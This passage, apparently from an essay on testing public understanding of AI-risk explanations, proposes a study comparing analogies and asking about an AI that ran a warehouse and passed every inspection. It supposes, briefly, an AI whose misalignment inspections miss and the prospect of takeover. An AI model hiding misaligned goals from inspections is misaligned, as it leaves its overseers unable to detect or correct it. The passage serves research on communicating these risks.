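| Trippenbach and colleagues | Asked only which messages were most and least compelling |

People who misunderstand an explanation will usually say they understand it, so asking them isn't enough. Hou and colleagues used a quiz, which was the right method because they could have compared the scores of people who read different versions. But their questions checked whether people had read the articles, and someone can remember everything in an article without understanding its main point.

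A better test would have people apply the argument to a case they hadn't read about. Researchers could give one group the genie story, another the comparison with contraception, a third the child and the schemer, and a fourth an explanation without a comparison. Everyone would then read about an AI that has run a warehouse for two years and passed every inspection. Researchers could ask whether clearer instructions would remove every danger the argument describes, what the inspections could have missed, and whether the AI would have to hate people to harm them. People who had read only about the genie would probably answer yes to the first question, overlooking inner misalignment.

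The researchers would ask separately how likely people thought a takeover was, and repeat both sets of questions a month later. This would let them distinguish two texts that looked equally successful at Harvard or in a focus group. One text might raise people's estimates but leave them convinced that the danger is an angry robot, while the other might leave the estimates as scattered as before but help people on both sides say which step they disagreed about. The researchers would have to mark answers by what the argument claims, not by whether it is true, so that Narayanan could reject the conclusion and still get full marks.
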